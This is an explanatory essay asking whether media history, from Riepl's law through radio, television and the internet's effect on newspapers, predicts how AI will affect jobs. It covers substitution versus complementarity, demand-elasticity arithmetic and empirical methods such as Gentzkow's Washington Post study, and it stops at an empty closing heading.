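# Do radio, television and the internet predict what AI will do to jobs?

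## The claim that new media do not destroy old ones

Riepl's law is the hypothesis that new media do not eliminate existing media but only push them into other uses. Wolfgang Riepl, a German classicist and newspaper editor, proposed it in 1913. Its best-known illustrations are from the twentieth century, when people kept buying newspapers after radio arrived and kept listening to the radio after television arrived. In such comparisons, the new medium is the one that arrives later and competes with the old one or changes how people make it.

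The idea now appears in arguments about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Forecasts of its effect on employment range from very little to the loss of most office jobs. Writers who expect little harm often cite precedents, including media history. Riepl's sentence, however, was about means of communication and left out the people who earned a living from them. How well it predicts jobs depends on how closely employment in a medium follows the medium's survival.

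### Riepl's law and its critics

Meier's *100 Jahre Riepl'sches Gesetz* (2014) traces the sentence that made Riepl famous to an aside in an introductory chapter of his book, the first systematic survey of how news travelled in the ancient world. Riepl claimed that once people have adopted simple means of communication and found them usable, even the most highly developed ones never wholly and permanently drive them out, though the simple ones have to serve other purposes. His Roman material fitted this claim. A letter was at first a personal message that a messenger delivered aloud, and people in antiquity kept sending spoken letters after writing had become an everyday matter.

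Riepl called the pattern a basic law "gewissermassen", or "as it were". Media scholars attached his name to it decades later and dropped that qualification. By the 1960s, as Seufert and Wilhelm note in *Wie stark verdrängen oder ergänzen sich (neue und alte) Medien?*, German researchers had extended it to the mass media as a "law of complementarity". It circulated in English in an even looser form. The short Boing Boing post *Riepl's Law* describes a "convergence" of old and new media, which Riepl's sentence does not mention.

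Meier lists cases for and against the claim. The telephone did not end letter-writing, and cinemas responded to television by making a visit more of an experience. But the telegraph has disappeared, and so has Minitel, the French online service that preceded the web. Messengers and town criers, who were both a medium and an occupation, survive only as folklore, so the occupation disappeared with the medium. Meier concludes that the claim cannot be called a law, though he still finds it useful for asking how a medium's function changes.

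Seufert and Wilhelm repeat an earlier scholar's more damaging criticism, that the law has very little content. Read strictly, it holds as long as one person anywhere in the world still uses the old medium, so it is compatible with almost any loss of readers, income or staff. Seufert and Wilhelm add that the economic consequences begin when people partly replace a medium, long before they abandon it.

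Much media research assumes that people choose a medium for the needs it meets, such as information, entertainment or contact with others. A new medium draws people away from an old one to the extent that both meet the same needs and the new one meets them better. Since a new medium is seldom better at everything, old media rarely disappear completely. This reasoning does not predict how much use of the old medium will remain, which has to be measured.

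Early findings can also mislead. Hagen, in *Riepls Gesetz im Online-Zeitalter*, tested Riepl's law on the internet at the end of the 1990s with a representative survey of the German population. Regional subscription newspapers showed small losses, but the internet had otherwise barely affected the use of older media. Hagen concluded that the internet was following the law "bis auf weiteres" (until further notice), because people spent too little time online and online services differed too much from newspapers and broadcasting, but both conditions later changed.

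### Publishers and economists

Publishers found the law reassuring. In 2006 Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of Axel Springer, the German group that owns the tabloid Bild, cited it to argue that newspapers would outlast the internet. In an interview the next year, *Axel Springer's Mathias Döpfner* (Carugati, 2007), he said that Bill Gates had predicted in 1990 that no newspapers would exist by 2000, but that in 2000 newspapers made the highest profits in their history. He added that Axel Springer's papers were now earning record profits too, and that classified advertising, which he had written off two years earlier, had grown by more than 20 per cent in a year at some German papers.

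Döpfner was defending the content business and cared less about paper. He doubted that anyone would read news on paper in fifty years, and he welcomed the prospect of electronic paper because it would slash the cost of printing and distribution, which included the wages of printers and delivery staff.

Axel Springer then fared better than its newspapers. It sold every German-language daily it owned except Bild and Die Welt, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and found its new business largely in digital classifieds. Döpfner told the magazine that classified ads, once unthinkable without a newspaper, "can exist perfectly well without journalism". DW's *Axel Springer to cut jobs, warns AI could replace journalism* (2023) reports both his February 2023 announcement of job cuts in production, layout, proofreading and administration and his warning about AI. In the memo, quoted by Fortune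 (2023), he wrote that AI could make independent journalism better than ever, "or simply replace it". He did not use media history to calm fears of AI, as he had with the internet.

*How the Internet Changed the Market for Print Media* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2023) begins by noting that existing media have repeatedly proved resilient. Music sales kept rising after radio broadcasting began, and radio kept prospering after television launched. The paper treats this resilience as something to explain, and it also cites two studies in which television sharply reduced the readership of local American newspapers. It frames the outcome as depending on whether the old and new media are substitutes or complements.

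People use less of a product when a substitute for it becomes available or cheaper, and more of it when a complement does. A household that cancels its newspaper because it now reads the news online has substituted one for the other. Hagen's example of a complement is the listings magazine, which people need more when they watch more television. An old medium can be a complement to one new medium and a substitute for the next, so surviving earlier newcomers does not guarantee that it will survive another.

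### How the AI debate uses history

Few writers on AI and employment make the media comparison in full. Most only list newspapers or the internet alongside cash machines, spreadsheets and tractors. Those who make the full comparison tend to work in media, and they are defending firms more than jobs.

Laforet, a strategist writing for an advertising trade site, makes the fullest case for this claim in *The Zombie Industry* (2026). She argues that radio took national advertising from newspapers, so newspapers became indispensable local institutions, and that television repeated the pattern. In her view, each new way of distributing content increased the total amount people consumed, and somebody still had to produce it. Because AI models also train on what publishers produce, she concludes that publishers "will survive AI too". In Bizcommunity's *Will AI kill the radio star?*, Alfie Jay, managing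 director of the South African station Algoa FM, makes a shorter version of the argument, saying AI is no more likely to kill radio than video or television was.

Laforet's evidence is less reassuring for employees than for owners. She notes that in many cities the only surviving newspaper reached profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent, but this implies that its rivals had closed. She concedes that many local papers collapsed after the internet arrived, and blames weak brands and a failure to adapt. She could say the same of any publisher that closes, so no closure could count as evidence against her claim. She answers the objection that AI produces text as well as distributing it by saying that AI cannot do the original reporting and verification that readers pay for. If so, the effect on jobs depends on how much of a publisher's payroll goes on that work.

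Writers who look at the whole economy draw on a wider range of precedents. Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 book *The End of Work* suggested that machines might eventually eliminate two-thirds of jobs. An article published by Econlib in September 2025 contrasts this with the nearly 4.8 million people who now work in American computer occupations. The article does not discuss newspapers, although its subject is the internet.

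Sigelman (2025) argues in *How the Internet Rewired Work* that the internet's effect on a job depended on the range of tasks in it. Travel agents had one core task, booking, and websites took it over. This is a case of displacement, in which a new technology lowers the demand for a kind of work, whether or not the workers find other jobs. Most jobs combine judgment, coordination and hands-on work, so the internet replaced some of their tasks but not the whole occupation. Sigelman expects AI to affect jobs in the same way.

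Travel agents also appear in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, a 2026 essay from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Payrolls at American travel agencies are about half what they were in 2000, which the essay attributes to technology. It argues that the agents found work elsewhere, while pay at the remaining agencies rose from 87 to 99 per cent of the national average. Its evidence that the agents found other work is that about the same share of Americans work as in 2000, adjusted for ageing, but this national figure does not show what happened to the agents.

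Optimists also argue that if legal advice or software becomes cheaper and people want far more of it, firms may need as many workers as before. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, makes this argument using the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that using a resource more efficiently often raises total consumption of it. The argument depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one per cent. If web design becomes 10 per cent cheaper and customers order 20 per cent more of it, the elasticity is 2.

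Technology can also create new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. Sigelman gives the example of social-media managers, an occupation that few could conceive of in 1998 and that now employs 65,000 people. The R Street Institute cites an MIT commission's figure that 63 per cent of jobs in 2018 had titles that did not exist in 1940. Such figures are good evidence that the amount of work is not fixed. They are weaker evidence about AI, because new tasks employ people only if people keep an advantage in them, and a machine that learns cognitive work in general might learn the new tasks too.

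The a16z essay relies most on electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Such a technology is one that firms use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Around 1900, 5 per cent of American factories ran their machines on electricity. By 1930, after factories had reorganised around it, electricity supplied almost 80 per cent of manufacturing power. Radio and television never spread through production like this, so anyone who regards AI as a general-purpose technology has some reason to prefer electricity or the internet to them as a precedent.

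John Burn-Murdoch, chief data reporter of the Financial Times, is one of the few to bring newspapers into the argument about jobs. His April 2026 column, *What the AI ‘jobpocalypse’ narrative misses*, starts from the point that whether a technology can do a task only partly determines employment. Software made web developers far more productive, but their numbers grew because demand grew faster. Demand for most manufactured goods had already reached its limit, so higher productivity cut manufacturing jobs. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because regulation and insurance effectively prohibit fully automated radiology. Spreadsheets were disastrous for bookkeeping clerks but greatly helped accountants.

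Burn-Murdoch's column mentions newspapers in one sentence, as an example of how hard such effects are to foresee. Few people, he writes, expected online advertising and search engines to undermine the newspaper business. GlobeSt, a property news site, reported on the column and added that the internet's impact "came less from automation in newsrooms" than from the collapse of the advertising model. Burn-Murdoch does not draw that contrast himself, but it is useful because it separates jobs lost to automation from jobs lost when an employer's source of income collapses.

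Sceptics of the reassuring view also have precedents, including some of the optimists' own. Optimists often use cash machines to show that automation spares jobs, because banks went on employing tellers after installing them. Tellers did lose their jobs later, according to onlydeadfish's *Fish Food 684*, which draws on the writer David Oks, when smartphones let customers bank without visiting a branch. MDRC's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption* argues that the American factory is the closest template for office work. Manufacturing employment fell from 19.6 million in 1979 to 11.5 million in 2009, in five drops that each came with a recession, and it never fully recovered from any of them.

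Other sceptics doubt that old precedents apply at all. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes research on nearly 200 years of inventions and jobs, in which technology from the mid-nineteenth century onward replaced manual tasks and lowered the relative demand for blue-collar work, whereas AI does the opposite. If that is right, it weakens the analogy with factories as much as the one with tractors. Ferguson (2026), in *The AI Takeover of All Media Is Coming*, expects a reckoning for fiction, photography, radio, music and journalism, nearly the reverse of Riepl's law.

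### Three channels from technology to jobs

GlobeSt's contrast between advertising and newsroom automation can be generalized. A new technology can reduce employment in an old medium in at least three ways.

In the competition channel, the new technology takes customers or advertisers from the firms that employ the workers. When classified ads moved to websites, newspapers lost money that had paid for reporters, although the websites did no reporting. Burn-Murdoch describes the same effect in retail, where shop assistants lost their jobs because shoppers went online, not because robots replaced them.

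In the automation channel, the new technology does a task that employers used to pay workers to do. For example, software corrects pages in place of proofreaders, and spreadsheets do arithmetic that bookkeeping clerks once did.

In the reach channel, the new technology lets one worker serve a much larger audience, so serving everyone takes fewer workers. Once radio can broadcast one orchestra to every town, a dance hall can switch on a radio instead of hiring local players.

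The familiar reassurances from media history are mostly about competition between media. Radio could draw readers and advertisers away from a newspaper, but it could not write the articles or lay out the pages. Generative AI can compete with a news site by answering the question that would have sent a reader there, and it can also draft and proofread the site's copy. The survival of newspapers after radio is therefore decent evidence about whether publishers can withstand competition from AI, but poor evidence about whether AI will replace their staff. Cases in which a new medium changed how people made the old one, or let a few performers replace many, should be better evidence about jobs.

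A medium can also survive while its jobs disappear. Bhuller and colleagues followed Norwegian newspapers as broadband spread and found that none closed, but the firms protected their profits largely by cutting labour. Fortune (2025) compares the future of old news media to that of opera and orchestral music, which have survived competition from records, radio, Hollywood and the internet. After what the magazine calls a century of decline, North America still has 203 opera companies employing 40,000 people and 1,600 orchestras employing 160,000 musicians, and it would consider similar numbers for the press a cause for celebration.

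The survival of a medium, the revenue of its firms, the number of jobs it supports and the fate of the people who held those jobs are separate outcomes, and one can improve while another gets worse. According to the a16z essay, roughly one million bookkeeping jobs were lost to spreadsheets and 1.5 million financial analyst jobs were gained, a net increase of half a million. Whether the existing bookkeepers shared in that gain depends on how many of them became analysts, which the totals don't show.

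## Stating the comparison with AI so that it can fail

"Radio did not kill newspapers" is true, but nothing about AI follows from it until someone specifies what to count, over how long and against what standard. Like Riepl's law, it is compatible with almost any loss of staff. A claim that could turn out false would be that the number of Americans working as editors in 2032 will be no more than a tenth lower than in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

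### Five outcomes

Each case in media history has five outcomes to score: the old medium's audience (how many people use it and for how long), the revenue of its firms, the number of jobs in the old medium, the number of jobs in the new one, and what happened to incumbent workers. Jobs in the new medium need their own count because radio stations hired announcers and engineers regardless of what happened at newspapers. Incumbent workers are the people already in the occupation when the new technology arrived, and the last outcome includes whether they kept their jobs, what they earned afterwards and where they went if they left.

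A good score on one of these is weak evidence about the next. Readers can stay while advertisers leave, and firms choose how much of their revenue to spend on staff, as the Norwegian newspapers did when they cut labour to protect their profits. A new medium may create many jobs or few, often in other cities and requiring other skills.

Job totals are especially poor evidence of how incumbents fare. The people who lose jobs to an innovation are not necessarily the ones who get the jobs it creates later, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) points out. Workers who lose their jobs this way often suffer lasting damage to their incomes, social ties and health. An occupation can also shrink without hurting anyone already in it, if employers stop recruiting and wait for older staff to retire. The loss then falls on people who would have entered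 the occupation later, and a study that follows only incumbents will miss it.

For AI, jobs in the new medium are the hardest to score. According to a review from Brookings, an American think tank, research on AI and the demand for labour concentrates on occupations that exist today, because only those have employment figures. A comparison limited to those occupations counts the jobs that AI removes but few of the jobs it creates.

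### Output times labour per unit

Employment in any line of work equals the amount it produces multiplied by the labour each unit takes. These two quantities can move in opposite directions, as they did in American cotton textiles in the nineteenth century. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) reports that output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold over the century, which cut the labour in each yard of cloth to about a thirtieth. Consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour.

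In the competition channel, output falls and labour per unit stays the same, so a firm that loses a fifth of its sales to a rival needs a fifth fewer workers. Newspapers differ a little, because a reporter does the same work on an article for ten thousand readers as for a hundred thousand. Losing readers reduces newsroom work when revenue falls and the publisher can no longer afford as many articles.

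In the automation channel, labour per unit falls, and output may rise in response. Suppose a technology removes a share s of the labour in each unit, so that labour per unit becomes (1 − s) times what it was. If labour is the only cost, the machine is free and firms pass the whole saving on to buyers, the price also becomes (1 − s) times what it was. Buyers respond according to ε, the price elasticity of demand, and the quantity they buy is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−ε). Multiplying the new quantity by the new labour per unit gives the change in employment:

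employment after ÷ employment before = (1 − s)^(1 − ε)

If s = 0.3, the technology removes 30 per cent of the labour needed per unit of output and the price falls by 30 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy about 20 per cent more, too little to make up for the labour saved, so employment falls by about 16 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy about 71 per cent more and employment rises by about 20 per cent. With an elasticity of exactly 1, employment does not change. The same technology doing the same tasks can therefore raise or lower employment, depending on the elasticity of demand in each market.

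A 30 per cent saving in labour is the same as a 43 per cent rise in output per worker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI usually raises productivity by 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies of single tasks and by 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces. The workplace range corresponds to a labour saving, s, of roughly 0.13 to 0.23, and less for a whole job if AI helps with only some of its tasks.

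If a unit is one person hearing one performance, the reach channel is an extreme case of falling labour per unit. An orchestra that plays to ten dance halls at once by radio cuts the labour per listener by 90 per cent, so the number of listeners would have to rise tenfold to keep as many musicians in work.

A technology can affect employment through two channels at once. If AI answers take away a fifth of a publisher's output, while automation alone would have raised its employment by 20 per cent, the two effects multiply to 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, leaving the publisher with about 4 per cent fewer staff. The survival of newspapers after radio is evidence only about the first effect, the loss of output.

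### What changes when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every hour saved lowers the price, which favours workers. The table shows the change in employment under conditions less favourable to them, again for a technology that removes 30 per cent of the labour in each unit.

| Price elasticity of demand | Labour is the only cost, machine is free | Labour is half of all costs, machine is free | Labour is the only cost, machine costs 70% of the wages it saves |
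|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −24% | −27% |
| 1.0 | 0% | −18% | −23% |
| 1.5 | +20% | −11% | −19% |
| 2.0 | +43% | −3% | −15% |

If labour is only half of a firm's costs, removing 30 per cent of the labour lowers the price by 15 per cent, and employment falls unless the elasticity of demand is above about 2.2. The same figures apply to a firm whose only cost is labour and which keeps half of the saving as profit. If that firm keeps the whole saving, the price does not change and employment falls by 30 per cent whatever the elasticity.

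The cost of the machine matters even more. When it costs 70 per cent of the wages it saves, the price falls by only 9 per cent and the break-even elasticity rises to about 3.8. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) reached a similar result by simulating a labour market in which AI systems apply for vacancies alongside 300 people. When AI cost 70 per cent of the human wage, about 22 fewer people had jobs at an elasticity of 1.5, 12 fewer at 2, two fewer at 4 and about one fewer at 8. The parameters are stylised and wages never adjust, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate the effect in any real market.

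In the simulation, people did worse when AI was more expensive. At the full human wage and an elasticity of 2, firms dismissed nobody to make room for AI, yet nearly 28 fewer people had jobs. This was because firms had less reason to expand, and AI applicants, which faced none of the delays of a human job search, still filled many of the openings. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that a farm machine only slightly better than a labourer would have eliminated jobs without making food much cheaper. Supermarket self-checkouts, for example, replace cashiers without lowering grocery prices. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call this "so-so automation".

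The formula also holds wages fixed. If displaced workers accept lower pay, prices fall further and more of the jobs survive, but a headcount would not show the pay cut.

Bessen's work most undermines the assumption that elasticity is constant. He ranks the uses of a good by how much buyers value them. When cloth was expensive, a household bought only what it valued most, such as a first set of clothes, so a lower price could add many less valuable uses. Once closets were full and cloth had spread to curtains and upholstery, further price cuts brought few new sales. Under several common assumptions about how these values are distributed, elasticity is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones, so employment first rises and then falls as a technology keeps improving.

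Bessen estimated these elasticities for three American industries, and calls the figures very rough. For cotton cloth the elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. At the later values, almost all labour savings become job losses. Production workers in broadwoven textiles fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports, though Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand. His model fits consumption in all three industries closely, but smooth long-run trends are easy to fit. The model also leaves out substitutes, which are central when one medium competes with another.

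Productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling. Bessen concludes that the speed of automation determines how fast employment changes, and the elasticity of demand determines whether it rises or falls. Fast progress in AI is therefore not in itself a reason to expect job losses. But it could saturate a market sooner, so he limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years. Media may be closer to saturation than most industries. People have limited time to read and watch, and many already pay nothing for online news, so a lower price cannot attract them.

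This arithmetic does not cover work that machines take over completely. As s approaches 1, the formula gives unlimited employment for any elasticity above 1, although at s = 1 nobody is left doing the work. Bessen says that demand stops mattering once no human is needed, and that this had seldom happened. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the more general point that an occupation expands only if demand is sensitive to price and technology does not easily replace the people in it. Firms that can easily replace people with machines will keep raising s as the machines improve.

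The missing number is usually ε itself. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report by OpenAI, estimates it for more than 900 occupations by asking one of the company's models how much more of each occupation's output people would buy if the price fell by 10 per cent. The model rated demand for the work of software developers and graphic designers among the most elastic, editors in the middle and firefighters among the least. Richmond calls the values model-generated proxies and says they are no substitute for causal evidence. The report uses them to put 12 per cent of jobs in a group that could grow with AI and 18 per cent in a group at higher risk of automation, but adds that the groups are not forecasts of job losses. It would therefore be hard to show from later employment figures that the grouping was wrong.

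Software offers the closest thing to a current test of the comparison. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that the number of American developers grew by more than 400,000 after ChatGPT appeared, to 2.5 million in February 2026. Output per developer grew by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, but software output grew by about 9.3 per cent a year, so the industry needed more people. Bessen takes this as a sign of elastic demand, but these figures do not measure the elasticity, because demand for software may have grown for reasons unrelated to its price. He says the trend would reverse if people lost interest in new or better software, or if software no longer needed humans to design or check it.

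### Choosing the cases

Most lists of media that survived consist mainly of newspapers, radio, cinema and television. They leave out vaudeville, the American variety theatre of the early twentieth century, and the orchestras that accompanied silent films. A list drawn from today's media can hardly show anything except survival. Pessimists tend to make the opposite selection, picking lamplighters and lift operators, and they also learn nothing about how common such cases are.

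The teller story is popular partly for this reason. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications firms, uses it as an example of labour-saving technology that created jobs. Its account begins by recalling that people expected tellers to disappear like telephone switchboard operators, who are themselves an example of technology eliminating jobs.

A fairer method is to list the occupations before the technology arrives and follow every one. Bessen did something close to this with the 271 occupations in the American census of 1950. By 2010 most still existed in some form. Some had disappeared because demand for the service fell, as with boarding-house keepers, and others because a newer technology made the service obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Only lift operators had disappeared mainly because a machine did their work.

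This is good evidence that automation rarely eliminates whole occupations, and it avoids choosing cases by their outcome. But its standard for survival is very low, since telephone operators and textile workers count as survivors however few remain. The list also correctly puts telegraph operators outside automation, but they still lost their work through the competition channel. A media version would list every paid way of delivering news and entertainment in, say, 1920, and score all five outcomes for each.

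### Horizon, unit and threshold

The choice of dates also affects the result, as figures for bank tellers show. Their employment roughly doubled from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. CCIA starts in the 1980s and reports a smaller rise, from around 500,000 to nearly 600,000, while the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015) reports that numbers held steady or rose slightly as cash machines spread. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and expects 13 per cent fewer by 2035. If the series are comparable, teller employment fell by more than 40 per cent from 2010 to 2025 but rose slightly over the whole period from 1970, during which the American workforce roughly doubled.

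*Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) made bank tellers famous as evidence that technology moves workers into new jobs more than it replaces them. According to Bessen's figures, as given in Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. On these figures, the total number of tellers in urban branches fell by about 7 per cent (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93).

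Teller jobs fell later, with the arrival of online banking and smartphones, which a strict test would score separately from cash machines. Such separation is difficult for AI because systems with very different abilities share one name, and a verdict on the AI of 2023 may not hold for its successors. Tests over short periods have already misled people about media, as when German newspapers seemed safe from the internet at the end of the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service says AI may change work faster than electric motors did, because much office work is already done on computers.

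The choice of which jobs to count can reverse the conclusion as easily as the choice of date, as with bookkeepers and accountants after the spreadsheet. The number of people with the title "computer programmer" has fallen for decades, while the number of software developers has risen. Fortune (2026) reports that retail employment is 15 to 16 million, about the same as in the 1990s, and treats this as proof that e-commerce did not kill it, but the same number is a smaller share of a larger workforce. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI reduces demand for workers in exposed occupations, and that growth at the firms adopting it offsets most of the loss. Even farming can count as a success when we count jobs across the whole economy, since other sectors absorbed the workers it shed.

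The claim should determine whose jobs are counted. Someone who tells translators that their jobs are safe has to count translators, and someone who doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment has to look at employment across the whole economy. Most evidence from media history is about a medium or an industry, which is broader than one occupation but narrower than the economy.

The comparison also needs a threshold for saying that complementarity held. Strictly, the word requires a rise in use of the old medium, but many people who cite media history mean only that it suffered no serious loss. A reasonable rule is to count a rise of more than 10 per cent in an outcome as complementarity, a fall of more than 10 per cent as substitution or displacement, and anything in between as inconclusive. The threshold is arbitrary, but it is low enough to register the 16 per cent loss in the worked example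 and high enough to ignore small errors in the data. Its main advantage is that it is set before the results are known.

Urban tellers were too close to this line in 2004 to classify, and tellers as a whole fell far below it between 2010 and 2025. For AI, a ten-year horizon ends in 2032. Employment figures up to late 2026 can show that an occupation has already fallen below the line, but not that one still above it will stay there.

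## Telling substitutes from complements in the data

To measure how a new medium affected an old one's audience, a researcher has to estimate how many people would have used the old medium if the new one had never arrived. The easiest way is to compare people who use the new medium with people who don't, but for news this tends to give the wrong answer, because people who like news use several sources of it.

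Suppose a town has 100 news lovers and 100 other people. At first there is no news website, and 80 per cent of the news lovers and 20 per cent of the others read a printed newspaper, so the paper has 100 readers. Then a news website opens, and 80 of the news lovers and 20 of the others use it. Using it cuts each person's chance of reading the paper by 10 percentage points.

| | Website users who read print | Non-users who read print |
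|---|---|---|
| News lovers | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Others | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 58 of 100 (58%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

The newspaper has lost 10 of its 100 readers, so the website is a substitute. But anyone who surveyed the town would find that website users are far more likely than non-users to read print, and might conclude that the two are complements. Most users are news lovers and most non-users are not. That difference alone would create a gap of 36 points, which the website's real effect reduces by 10 points to 26. Comparing people with the same taste for news gives the right answer in both rows, but surveys usually record age, education and income, which only partly capture that taste.

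### The Washington Post and its website

In the early 2000s, newspaper publishers were arguing over whether free websites drew readers away from their printed papers. Matthew Gentzkow studied this question for Washington, DC, in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarity* (Gentzkow, 2007). The working-paper version (Gentzkow, 2006) describes a survey of 16,179 adults in and around the city. Between March 2000 and February 2003, a market research firm asked them which local papers they had read, in print and online, over the previous 24 hours and the previous five weekdays. On an average day, the printed Washington Post had about 1.8 million readers in the area, and its website had 406,000.

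The raw answers show much the same pattern as the invented town. Of the 1,499 people who had read the website in the past day, 59 per cent had also read the printed Post, compared with 40 per cent of the 14,600 who had not read the website.

Readership totals suggested instead that the website was a substitute for the print paper. As the website's audience grew, the Post lost about one print reader for every four that the website gained. But print readership had begun falling in 1994, two years before the website opened, and the decline did not speed up much afterwards. The Post was also raising its subscription price during those years.

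Gentzkow therefore built a model in which each person chooses, every day, any combination of the Post, its website and the smaller Washington Times, or none of them. The value that a person gets from reading both the Post (A) and the website (B) is

u(A and B) = u(A) + u(B) + Γ

where Γ is the amount that reading one adds to the value of reading the other. If Γ is positive, the two are complements, and if it is negative, they are substitutes. Most earlier models of new products assumed that each buyer picks exactly one product, which rules out complements from the start.

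Survey answers alone are not enough to estimate Γ. Many people may read both A and B because each makes the other more worthwhile, or because a taste for news raises both u(A) and u(B). Gentzkow used two further kinds of information to tell these explanations apart.

One way to tell whether a newspaper's website and its printed paper are complements or substitutes is to look at something that makes the website easier to reach without changing the printed paper, such as internet access at work. If the two are complements, people with access at work should read more print than people without it. If they are substitutes, people with access should read less. If people read both only because they like news, access should make no difference to how much print they read.

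The other source of evidence was how the same person's reading varied from day to day. Someone who finds the two papers complementary will tend to read both on some days and neither on others. A news lover who treats them as substitutes will also read each one often, but on different days. The survey asked separately about the past 24 hours and the past five weekdays, which gave Gentzkow a limited view of this pattern.

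The estimated effect of the website depends on which differences between people the model includes.

| Differences between people that the model includes | Change in daily print readers caused by the website | Change in yearly print profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | +51,897 | +$10.6 million |
| Those the survey records, such as age, education, job and party | +25,655 | +$5.2 million |
| Recorded and unrecorded differences | −26,822 | −$5.5 million |

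The sign reverses only in the last row. Controlling for everything the survey recorded halved the apparent benefit to print, but the estimate still had the wrong sign.

A simpler regression shows the same reversal. After controls for age, education, job and politics, website readers were 4.6 percentage points more likely to have read the printed Post over five weekdays. When Gentzkow used only the differences in website reading that came from internet access at work and similar circumstances, website readers were 41 points less likely to have read it. Gentzkow warned against taking the size of the second estimate at face value. The full model implies a much smaller loss, about seven print readers for every 100 daily website readers.

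The website reduced the Post's print readership by about 1.5 per cent, and the lost profit was small compared with the $33.2 million a year the website brought in. The model predicts that if the website had not existed, 27 per cent of the people who read only the website on a given day would have read the printed Post instead, and 69 per cent would have read none of the three papers.

The method assumes that internet access at work is unrelated to a taste for print. That assumption could fail if, for example, people who like reading end up in office jobs. If this were a serious problem, adding detailed controls for occupation should have weakened the result, but it made the result slightly stronger. A bigger limitation is that the survey contained no useful variation in prices, so the results rely more than usual on the mathematical form of the model, as Gentzkow acknowledged.

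The model also holds advertising revenue per print reader fixed, so it measures competition for readers but leaves out advertisers who moved online while readers stayed, including those who went to classified sites such as Craigslist. Given the evidence on readers in 2003, Gentzkow reasonably concluded that online newspapers did not appear to threaten the survival of print, if Washington was typical.

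### Comparing places and firms

The website became available to everyone in Washington on the same date, so Gentzkow had to model both its effect and readers' tastes to tell them apart. When a technology reaches some places years before others, researchers can use a simpler design called a rollout study, which compares the early places with the later ones before and after the technology arrives.

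Suppose a newspaper sells 100 copies a day in each of two towns. Television reaches one town, and sales there fall to 88. Over the same period, sales in the other town, which doesn't have television yet, fall to 95. The first town lost 12 copies and the second 5, so the estimated effect of television is a loss of 7 copies a day. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Lasting differences in taste between the towns don't bias the estimate, because the method compares each town with its own past.

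The estimate is right only if newspaper sales in both towns would have changed by the same amount without television. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021) call this the parallel trends assumption in their survey of the method, *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. It would fail if, for example, television reached richer towns first and newspaper sales there were already changing at a different rate.

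The households that buy a technology first are unusual, so to avoid comparing them with everyone else, researchers often use availability as an instrument, meaning something that changes how many people use the technology but has no other connection with the outcome. Households choose whether to subscribe to broadband, but not when engineers connect their district. Bhuller and colleagues used this design in Norway and found that a 10-point rise in the share of households that could get broadband raised the share using it by about 1.5 points in the following year. If the same rise in availability cut newspaper sales by 0.3 per cent, each extra point of use would have reduced sales by 0.2 per cent.

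This calculation assumes that broadband availability affects newspapers only through the households that subscribe to broadband. It would be wrong if broadband also changed how newspapers worked, for instance by prompting them to open websites, but nearly nine in ten of the Norwegian papers already had a website by 2002, before most of the expansion.

Studies that rely on correlation have produced conflicting results. Bhuller and colleagues list an Italian study in which newspapers sold less where internet access and online news were more available, an American one that found little connection between internet adoption and newspaper circulation, and a Swedish survey in which broadband users read more news online but gave up little print. A British study that used differences in rainfall as an instrument for the spread of the internet found that the internet displaced a great deal of print.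 These studies also cover different countries, so their methods may not explain all of the disagreement.

Comparisons between places can miss part of a firm's response. A newspaper that loses readers in one town may cut pages or staff everywhere it sells, including in towns the technology has not yet reached. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing firms according to how much of each firm's market the technology had reached. Bhuller and colleagues also did this, using the places where each newspaper sold its copies at the outset. A newspaper with four-fifths of its sales in towns that got broadband early counts as more exposed than one with a fifth there. Studies of AI often rely on similar comparisons between more and less exposed occupations or firms, because ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once.

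### Checks to look for

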